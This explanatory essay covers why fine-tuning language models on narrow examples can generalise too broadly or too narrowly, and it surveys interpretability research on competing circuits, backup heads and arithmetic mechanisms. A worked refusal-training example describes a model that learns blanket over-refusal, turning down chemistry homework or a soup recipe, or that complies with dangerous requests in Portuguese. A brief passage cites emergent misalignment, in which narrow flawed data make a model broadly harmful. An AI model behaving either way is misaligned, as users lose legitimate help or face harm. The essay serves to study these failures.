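# Why fine-tuning on specific examples may fail to generalise as intended in large language models

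## What fine-tuning is, and why examples do not fix behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after its long initial training. Developers use it to turn a system that merely continues text into one that answers questions, writes code to a given standard or declines harmful requests. A developer collects hundreds or thousands of examples of the wanted behaviour, trains the model on them, and hopes the behaviour will carry over to other inputs. It often does, but training sometimes changes behaviour unrelated to the examples, and sometimes changes almost nothing except on inputs that closely resemble them.

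### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication by large matrices. The numbers in those matrices are the model's weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them. The model uses largely the same weights for a poem as for a tax question, and it has no separate set for chemistry that a developer could change on its own.

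Pre-training is the first and by far the longest stage. The weights start random, and training adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token better across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The models train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pre-training, then on 100 billion tokens of more selective text, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text they can handle. Fine-tuning comes last, and uses written demonstrations, then pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards.

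Training needs a number to reduce, and that number is the loss. For $N$ examples, each a prompt $x_i$ with a wanted answer $y_i$, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer. An answer with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and an answer with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss falls as the wanted answers become likelier.

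The computer lowers the loss in many small gradient steps. For each weight, it works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, $\nabla L$. Then it moves every weight a little way against its rate:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the current weights. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, starting from the pre-trained weights and computing the loss on a small new set of examples.

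The set can be very small. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, cite earlier work in which a thousand examples were enough to make a pre-trained model follow instructions well. The hypothesis in their title is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that later training merely brings it to the surface. To make this exact, they define the complexity of a task $T$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score $\delta$ on it, and then give the program access to the weights $\theta$ of a pre-trained model:

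$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\,\}$$

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program given the model, even though they would need a very long one without it. This is compatible with critics' objection that reaching the best possible score often takes a great deal of further training, because the length of the program depends on the target score. If a few examples can produce a rich behaviour, most of the content of that behaviour comes from the model's weights, and the developer did not choose it.

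### Demonstrations, rewards and adapters

Supervised fine-tuning trains on demonstrations. A person or another model writes the answers, and the gradient steps make those answers likelier. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts likelier. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, define the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises at a prompt $x$ as the average reward minus a penalty for change:

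$$J_x(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_x(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The sum runs over the answers $y$ that the model might give, and $r$ is the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence $D_x$ measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave with its initial weights $\theta_0$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that change. Training computes this penalty only at the training prompts, so it does not directly limit how the model's answers change at other prompts. Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model can already do, because progress requires attempts good enough to earn a reward, as *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) points out.

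Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that freezes the original matrices and adds to each the product of two thin ones. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a layer that used to compute $\theta_0 x$ now computes

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

where $\theta_A$ has only $r$ rows and $\theta_B$ only $r$ columns. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $r = 16$, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent. Usually $\theta_B$ starts at zero, so that the model begins exactly as pre-training left it. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), presents the method as a saving: for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, it can cut the number of trained weights ten-thousandfold. Whether the saving is free is less clear. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*,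 report that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, which is a reason not to assume that a lesson learned through LoRA generalises as it would under full fine-tuning.

### What the examples leave open

Whichever method a developer picks, the loss depends on the training prompts and on nothing else. Let $f$ and $g$ be two functions from prompts to answers, and suppose that

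$$f(x_i) = g(x_i) \quad \text{for every training prompt } x_1, \dots, x_N$$

Then $L(f) = L(g)$, whatever $f$ and $g$ do on any other prompt, so the loss does not favour the function the developer had in mind. The number of functions that fit the training examples equally well doubles with each further prompt that the model can either refuse or answer. Twenty such prompts allow $2^{20}$, or just over a million, ways to behave.

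Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that two settings of a model's weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both do well on the training data and yet differ on the test data. Training may reach either one, depending on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a given kind of model and training procedure to reach some solutions sooner than others. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than constraints. For example, $a + b = 10$ is satisfied by 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and infinitely many other pairs, and solving it cannot show which pair somebody meant. They also warn that testing may not reveal the difference, because developers normally test a model on held-out examples from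 the same source as the training examples, and two functions that agree on the training examples will usually agree on those too.

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tunes it on a thousand questions in English about making poisons and explosives, each with a polite refusal. The examples fit the rule "refuse dangerous requests", but they also fit "refuse chemistry" and, nearly as well, "refuse more often". These rules lead to different responses on three new prompts.

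| New prompt | "Refuse dangerous requests" | "Refuse chemistry" | "Refuse more often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the equation for burning methane | Answers | Refuses | Refuses more than before |
| Write an email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password | Refuses | Answers, if the model did so before | Refuses more than before |
| Give a recipe for lentil soup | Answers | Answers | Refuses slightly more than before |

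A model can fit a thousand careful examples by learning only to refuse more often. If training multiplies the odds of a refusal by 50 on every prompt, a model that already refused 90 per cent of the dangerous chemistry questions will refuse 99.8 per cent, and the loss will be close to zero. Refusals of the password email will rise from 50 to 98 per cent, of the methane question from 1 per cent to about a third, and of the soup recipe from one in ten thousand to one in two hundred. A tester who tried a handful of prompts could easily mistake this blanket shift for a sound rule applied a little too cautiously.

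The developer's data here are correct, but they do not determine which rule the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues stress the difference between this problem and faulty data. If the thousand examples had included refusals of harmless chemistry homework, the loss would have favoured the wrong rule, and the obvious fix would be better data. More varied examples do help in the present case, since a few hundred answered homework questions would count heavily against "refuse chemistry". But each addition excludes only the rules that somebody thought to exclude. For instance, all thousand questions were in English, so "refuse dangerous chemistry questions in English" fits them perfectly, and under that rule the model may answer the same question in Portuguese.

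This argument, though, applies to every learner and every finite set of examples, including the many cases in which fine-tuned models behave as their developers hoped. So it cannot explain on its own why a particular fine-tuning run goes wrong. It shows that something besides the examples determines what the model does on other inputs, but not what that something is.

### Too far, too close, and forgetting

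A model can apply a lesson more broadly than the developer intended. For example, a model that has learned to refuse chemistry questions may turn away a student who wants help with homework. The most discussed real case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure computer code, makes a model broadly harmful; *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) surveys the work on it. A model can also apply a lesson too narrowly, as when it refuses in English but complies in Portuguese. The same rule can fail in both ways. A model that refused all chemistry questions in English and none in Portuguese would refuse the student's homework question in English and help a poisoner who asked in Portuguese. It is also uncertain how widely a model will apply the lessons of alignment training, which is meant to instil good conduct. *Interpretability team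 priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists the need to predict how training will affect the alignment of later models as one reason the AI company Anthropic studies the insides of its models.

The essay *Narrow finetuning is different* calls these two tendencies "salience" and "fragility". Salience means that a trained concept appears where it doesn't belong, because training on narrow data has made it too prominent inside the model. Fragility means that what the model learned fails to hold when the context changes, though the essay presents this as a suspicion rather than a finding. It attributes other odd behaviour to the gap described above, where narrow data leave most of what a model does out of the loss. Large developers narrow this gap by fine-tuning on much broader mixtures, though a commenter on the essay replied that every later stage is narrow compared with pre-training. That seems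 right, and it means that research experiments and commercial training differ in degree.

Neither failure is the same as forgetting. A model trained hard on one task may get worse at others, and Chen and colleagues measure this as the average fall in accuracy over $M$ tasks that the training did not target:

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(\mathcal{A}(\pi_{\theta_0}, T'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\theta_T}, T'_j)\big)$$

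where $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ the model before training and $\pi_{\theta_T}$ the model after it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise keeps the retention of old abilities apart from the question of how far new learning generalises, and complains that comparisons of training methods often measure the former. A model that has forgotten its chemistry gives wrong answers about methane. A model that has learned "refuse chemistry" could still give the right answer, and declines to.

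Forgetting is not always easy to distinguish from training that spreads to other behaviour. Chen and colleagues include safety tests among their untargeted tasks, so they count it as forgetting when a model stops refusing harmful requests after training on arithmetic. One could equally say that the effects of the arithmetic training spread. Shah and colleagues offer a provisional test, under which a model is capable of a task if it needs only a little prompting or further training to perform it well, compared with learning it from scratch. By that standard, a model that refuses again after a few examples never lost the ability to refuse, and the fine-tuning changed its default behaviour.

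### Several routes to the same answer

Researchers look inside the model to study what determines its behaviour on new inputs. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. These differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A circuit is a set of model parts, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens) and neurons, that together carry out some computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim of circuit analysis as finding the smallest set responsible for a behaviour. A direction is a pattern in the activations that is associated with a concept or trait. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines it as a vector $v$ whose product $v^{T}a$ with the activations $a$ rises and falls with some property,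 such as how dangerous a request is. Researchers can add $v$ to the activations, or subtract it, and observe how the output changes.

Ablation is the corresponding test for parts. A researcher disables a part and measures how much worse the model then does at a task. The simplest way to disable a part is to set its activation to zero, but the rest of the model may never normally receive that value, so the drop in performance may reflect the unusual value as much as the loss of the part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore also uses the part's average activation over a set of altered inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to substitute the part's activation on a different input from the same task.

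The account to be tested is that, after pre-training, a large model already contains several solution routes for many tasks, meaning different internal computations that give the right output on the same inputs. In the refusal example, one route might respond to danger, another to chemical vocabulary, and a third might raise the chance of refusal everywhere. Gradient steps on the thousand examples strengthen whichever routes most readily lower the loss from the model's starting point, and this may be more than one. All the routes lead to a refusal on the training prompts, so neither the loss nor a test on similar questions shows which ones were strengthened. Telling them apart requires inputs where the routes give different outputs.

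This account could be wrong if a model has only one serious way of doing a task, or if fine-tuning builds new mechanisms instead of strengthening existing ones. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning frequently modifies existing mechanisms without replacing them entirely, which favours the account but does not show that the mechanisms were rivals. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* is closer to the full claim, since it describes a general and a narrow solution to the same harmful training data and examines why training arrives at the general one. Even if both solutions exist, the account must still explain why one is easier to strengthen than the other, because otherwise it could fit any result after the fact without predicting any.

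## Evidence that models hold several ways to solve one task

Researchers who report several solutions to one task may mean any of three things. Two models trained on the same data can reach different solutions because they started from different random weights. A single model can contain two complete solutions. A single model can also contain a shallow solution that works on ordinary inputs, plus other parts that correct it on harder ones. The account being tested requires competing solutions within one model, so evidence of two complete solutions there would support it most directly. A shallow solution with corrective parts would also support it, since training might strengthen the shallow part alone. Differences between training runs show that the data allow several solutions, but they are weaker evidence for the account because each finished model may hold only one.

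### Different training runs

The clearest case of training runs that learn different solutions comes from sorting. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to sort a list of $K$ different whole numbers from smallest to largest. The numbers were drawn at random from 1 to $N$, and in most experiments the training lists held 16 of them. Each model had two attention layers with one head each, although one layer is enough for the task. The order of the training data was the same in every run, and only the random starting weights varied.

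Gatmiry and colleagues trained models that perfectly sorted lists of 16 numbers, the training length. When they switched off the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and others fell to almost zero accuracy, with hardly any in between. Switching off the first layer broke every model. They call the models that could sort without the second layer single-stage and those that couldn't two-stage. The intact models were all equally accurate on 16 numbers, but on longer lists the two-stage models stayed nearly perfect and the single-stage models failed.

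The explanation lies in the gaps between neighbouring numbers. To continue a sorted list, the model must find the next larger number in the input, and the average distance to that number is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With $N = 256$, the average gap between numbers is about 15 in a list of 16 and about 2 in a list of 128, while every gap is exactly 1 in a list of all 256. A single-stage model spreads its attention over several numbers slightly larger than the current one and cannot reliably pick the right one when they are close together. It fails on a run of consecutive numbers even in a short list. Such runs almost never occur in random lists of 16, so this weakness adds almost nothing to the loss.

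In two-stage models, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second layer large ones. At medium gaps, the first layer seems to pass on an upper limit, so the second has to search only between the current number and that limit. At average gaps, the second layer attended to the correct next number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the first. This division also keeps the first layer's attention narrow. On lists eight times the training length, it attended to 3.1 numbers on average, compared with 8.7 in single-stage models.

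Many researchers expect simpler solutions to generalise better, and sorting is a counterexample. But the more elaborate solution does not always win either. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of model merely to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage models coped better with long lists. Two-stage models went wrong when many numbers lay close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models were weaker on lists with repeated numbers. The researchers suggest a reason for the second weakness. Attention goes to each item in proportion to the exponential of a score, so if the minimum has score $a_1$ and $n$ copies of the next number each have score $a_2$, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

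$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a_1 - a_2 > \log n$$

An extra layer may help the model reach that margin. Which solution generalises therefore depends on which inputs each one gets wrong and whether the new setting contains more of them, not just on how simple it is.

Small changes in the scale of the initial random weights can determine which solution a training run reaches. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 made all of the models two-stage, and with only the first layer's scale raised to 0.012, none became two-stage.

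These are tiny networks trained from scratch on one task, and part of the result depends on their size. With two heads per layer instead of one, every model was single-stage and could sort long lists. So the failure on long lists may well not carry over to real language models, which have many heads in each layer. The more general finding, that training can reach solutions with equal loss but different weaknesses, is more likely to carry over.

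An older example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how one small network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles with trigonometric formulas. On a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high as the answer itself, so the network uses several circles at different frequencies. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks use this "Clock" algorithm while others use a different one, "Pizza", and that details of the architecture can determine which one appears. Later work, cited by Gatmiry and colleagues, argues that some of these apparent differences are just different arrangements of weights and neurons for the same algorithm. This objection also matters for other tasks, because two circuits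 with different parts may still compute the answer in the same way, and would then generalise alike.

### A shallow core with parts added

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for rival solutions inside one fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second. A model can do well on MNLI by answering yes when the sentences share most of their words. The test set HANS contains pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor".

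They then pruned the fine-tuned model, removing half of its parts (in practice always attention heads) while keeping its predictions as close as possible to those of the full model. They repeated this with 12 random seeds, and all 12 subnetworks scored within 3 per cent of the full model on MNLI. On one kind of HANS pair, in which "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the actor ran, their accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 per cent. The subnetworks also had different strengths. The one that scored 50.2 per cent on the "if" pairs scored only 19.5 per cent on pairs with subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0 per cent on the "if" pairs and 41.4 per cent on the swapped pairs.

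This looks like a model with several rival solutions, which the competing-subnetworks hypothesis could explain. It holds that a network contains separate subnetworks with different solutions, and that the network generalises if training settles on a subnetwork that does. Researchers had developed the hypothesis for small networks that suddenly switch from memorising to general behaviour. Bhaskar and colleagues drew two predictions from it. First, the subnetworks should have no parts in common. Second, the model's effective size should shrink as it starts to generalise, because a sparse general solution replaces a dense one. Effective size is the size of the smallest subnetwork that comes within 3 per cent of the full model's accuracy on a test.

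Both predictions failed. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those from a harsher round of pruning that removed 70 per cent of the parts. If pruning had kept heads at random, 12 subnetworks of that size would be expected to share fewer than 0.0001 heads. The harshly pruned subnetworks still scored 74 to 76 per cent on MNLI but got almost everything on HANS wrong. The same nine heads appeared when the researchers pruned the model as it was just before it began to generalise. As accuracy on HANS rose during training, the effective size needed to match it rose steeply, while the size needed for MNLI stayed flat. The researchers concluded that BERT first learns a core of heads that compute simple features, and then generalises by adding heads that use the core's output.

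The core appears to hold more than the shortcut, since removing parts of it can make the model less careful. Four of its nine heads attend to words repeated across the two sentences. When the researchers removed a single one of the nine, in layer 4, accuracy on the swapped pairs fell from 86.7 to 45.4 per cent. When they removed it together with two others, accuracy fell to 3.6 per cent, while accuracy on MNLI fell by only 2.9 points. This is probably because a head that checks whether two nouns have changed places first needs information about which words the sentences share. Not all the shallow heads support other heads in this way, though. Removing one in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" pairs from 33.0 to 41.1 per cent.

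A version of the model with little besides the core therefore passes the ordinary test and fails the hard one, as a shallow solution would. But the better solution also uses the core, so a developer could not make such a model more robust by finding the shortcut and deleting it. The researchers found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are also small by present standards, and they warn that models with 7 billion weights or more may generalise differently.

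### Different circuits for variants of a task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) asked whether a larger model uses the same circuit for all examples of a task. They studied four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In entity binding, the prompt lists objects and boxes, and the model must name the object in a given box. The other two tasks were addition and completing a repeated sequence. For each task, they wrote variants that keep the rule but change the sentence structure, the number of items or the kind of content.

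They found a circuit for each variant, consisting of the 5 per cent of connections between parts that mattered most, and tested it on other variants. Their measure is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit preserves when they ablate everything outside it:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part ablated. A circuit with $f = 1$ does as well as the full model, and one with $f = 0$ does no better than the fully ablated model. A circuit transfers to another variant if it is about as faithful there as that variant's own circuit. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and two models with 7 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen and Llama families.

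| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the pairs. In the Qwen model, the circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. The many pairs in the middle column, where only one circuit transferred, are ambiguous. The model may use two partly different mechanisms, or one circuit may contain the other. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, while the circuit for two numbers failed on three. Only the seven pairs in the last column are clear evidence of different mechanisms, and even there the two circuits overlapped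 substantially. They shared a median of 45 per cent of their combined connections, against about 55 per cent for the other pairs.

These results also concern different prompts. Using one circuit for the first object and another for the eighth is not the same as having two ways to answer one prompt. The finding is more relevant to fine-tuning that fails to generalise. If a developer fine-tunes only on questions about the first object, and training mainly changes the connections specific to that variant, the model may improve little on questions about the eighth.

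*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) presents evidence against models having several ways to solve the same arithmetic task. The researchers gave three Llama models the same sums as bare symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that was important in all three formats. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from separate circuits.

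That conclusion is too strong for the experiment. The neurons they copied sit in the later layers, at the position just before the model answers, and many of them directly raise the score of particular numbers. Copying them from a correct run carries over much of the answer, which would correct the output whatever had gone wrong earlier. Naganna and colleagues also cite a finding that the parts of the model that carry the numbers to the end of a bare sum are not enough for word problems or code. A fair reading of both studies is that formats can share the last steps of a computation but differ in the earlier ones.

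### Two circuits for the same prompts

Rival routes in the full sense must give the same answer to the same prompt by different means. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports what look like such routes. The researchers searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do indirect object identification with all others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. Each of the two circuits had about 4 per cent of the model's connections and chose the right name every time. They shared 96 of their combined 2,351 connections, or 4.1 per cent, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections were common to all the circuits. Pairs of circuits for other standard tasks had similarly low overlaps.

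*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that these circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the circuits exist. A model with more than 30,000 connections contains an enormous number of possible subsets, and a search guided by accuracy may assemble one that works alone even if the full model never uses it as a unit. The paper's own theoretical argument gives some reason to suspect this. It shows that, under mild assumptions, as the number of subsets grows, some with little in common must produce nearly the same output. Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole heads and layers partly because very fine pruning can yield subnetworks that behave quite unlike the original model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows that a circuit which performs a task need not be the only one, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 has two methods of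 finding the name, or whether they would ever give different answers on another kind of prompt.

### Backup heads

Another kind of redundancy appears when researchers disable parts of a model. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output in the same task. When Wang and colleagues (2022) ablated these heads, other heads took over much of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same pattern for whole attention layers when a model recalls facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it in several model families on ordinary text, though the repair there was incomplete and varied a great deal from prompt to prompt.

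Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, put numbers on the GPT-2 case. The model normally prefers the right name to the wrong one by 2.57 logits (a logit is the raw score of a token, before the model turns scores into probabilities). Removing all three name movers changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would add up to. Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much more a head $u$ matters once a set of primary heads $S$ has gone:

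$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the output when they remove $u$ from the intact model, $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the change when $S$ is already missing, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. They prove that the comparison is necessary in some cases, since a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless head in tests of single parts in the undamaged model. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, their score ranked the known backups at 0.94, and the best of the methods that examine only the intact model managed 0.67. If fine-tuning can wake a dormant mechanism, a survey of the model beforehand could easily miss it.

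Other researchers doubt that most backups are dormant at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether factual statements were true. In each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, the researchers turned it down by degrees and measured how the contribution $E_r$ of other parts changed. A part that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then rise. A part that constantly pushes against the signal, and eases off as the signal weakens, should follow a straight line:

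$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, $\lambda = 0$ is no signal and $\lambda = -1$ is the signal reversed. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a reliable slope $\gamma_r$, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the part opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach in the name task followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. On this view, much of what looks like a second mechanism taking over is a brake coming off. The test does not exclude every other smooth curve, and 13 directions did not pass it, but it removes a good deal of the case for idle spare solutions.

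The effect also appears to shrink with size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion weights, that had trained on the same data in the same order. They removed enough of the important heads in each to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name, and split the harm that reached the output into

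$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the support removed, $R$ the relief from heads that normally hold the right name down, $B$ the change in all the other parts and $N$ a small correction for rescaling at the end. In the smallest model the rest of the network made up the whole loss. In the largest, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. The other attention heads offset about 80 per cent of what was left after $R$ in the smallest model and about 9 per cent in the largest. A second model family showed the same trend. This is one simple task, but it is a reason not to assume that large models are full of backups because GPT-2 is.

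Even a true backup head would only partly support the account of fine-tuning. If the backup copies the same name in the same way as the original head, strengthening it instead of the original would probably not change the model's behaviour on other inputs. A backup can explain surprising behaviour on new inputs only if it follows a different rule.

### Arithmetic as a bag of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models do arithmetic, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of the performance. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons in Llama3-8B to a simple rule. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other rules concern, for example, whether the first number is even. Each rule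 supports many possible answers, and the model answers 158 because that number has the most combined support. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

Deleting the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on the sums that rule applied to. Other rules still supported the right answer, which limited the drop. Deleting neurons from all the rules relevant to a given sum lowered accuracy far more. Slightly more rules applied to the sums the intact model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer too little support.

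This is a strong example of many mechanisms working on one prompt, but not of several complete solutions, since no single rule can do the sum. Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an independent method that the model might have used earlier in training, and found no sign of one. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from the point at which it could do arithmetic well, and at every stage accuracy collapsed when they removed 25 relevant neurons per layer. Fine-tuning could shift the balance among such a model's rules. For example, training on sums with results below 200 might strengthen the rules that serve that range and leave the others unchanged.

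A quite different description of the same ability comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also among those that Nikankin and colleagues studied. They found that the models represent a number $a$ from 0 to 99 as a point on a kind of helix:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{T}$$

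with the periods $T_i$ equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ a matrix fitted to the activations. The circle with period 10, for example, records the last digit. To add, GPT-J carries the helices of the two numbers to the final position with attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers read off the answer. This resembles the Clock algorithm from the small networks. When the researchers inserted fitted helices in place of the real activations, the model recovered most of its preference for the right answer.

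It is at least as likely that the two papers describe one computation at different levels of detail as that GPT-J adds in two ways at once, since a neuron that responds to even numbers can get that information from the circle with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a larger collection of rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes a different division, with separate groups of neurons for each digit of the result. It also cites a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer and another works out its last digit. For 47 + 38, the first would give something in the eighties and the second a 5. These pathways depend on each other, so they are complementary rather than competing methods. Training could still change one more than the other if the examples used it much more.

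### What circuit methods can establish

Ablation can show that a part matters to a particular model on particular inputs, and a circuit that works alone shows that its parts suffice, but neither result shows how many mechanisms the model uses. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had only 0.12 on addition, so the model clearly handles the two tasks differently. Yet the standard method, run on an equal mixture of both tasks, returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28 per cent belonged to both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit and 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who did not know about the mixture could have taken this for a single mechanism.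 Their remedy is to group the examples by which connections matter for each, then look for a circuit in every group. This separated the variants well in the seven clearest pairs, but for the other pairs the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

How much two circuits overlap also depends on the size of their components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits built from whole attention heads and blocks of neurons stayed much the same across sets of examples, but removing the circuit for a different task harmed performance about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits built from single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent. Low overlap between neuron circuits and high overlap between whole-head circuits are therefore both weak evidence about whether a model uses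 one mechanism or two.

Locating a circuit also does not show which rule it follows. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which of several candidate rules best predicts a model's comparisons, but acknowledges that a model may contain both exact computation and shortcuts, and that its methods cannot exclude either. Inputs that separate the candidate rules are more informative, such as the lists of consecutive numbers that Gatmiry and colleagues used and the sentences with swapped nouns that Bhaskar and colleagues used. Choosing such inputs requires first guessing what the candidate rules are, which is far easier for sorting than for honesty or refusal. Even a complete list of the rules in a model would not show which of them a gradient step will strengthen. To find that out, researchers have to compare the model before and after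 fine-tuning.

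## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show whether training built a new computation or changed how strongly the model uses an existing one. A new computation may be active only on inputs that resemble the training examples. An existing one probably already contributes to other behaviours, and strengthening it may change those too.

### A wrapper around an intact skill

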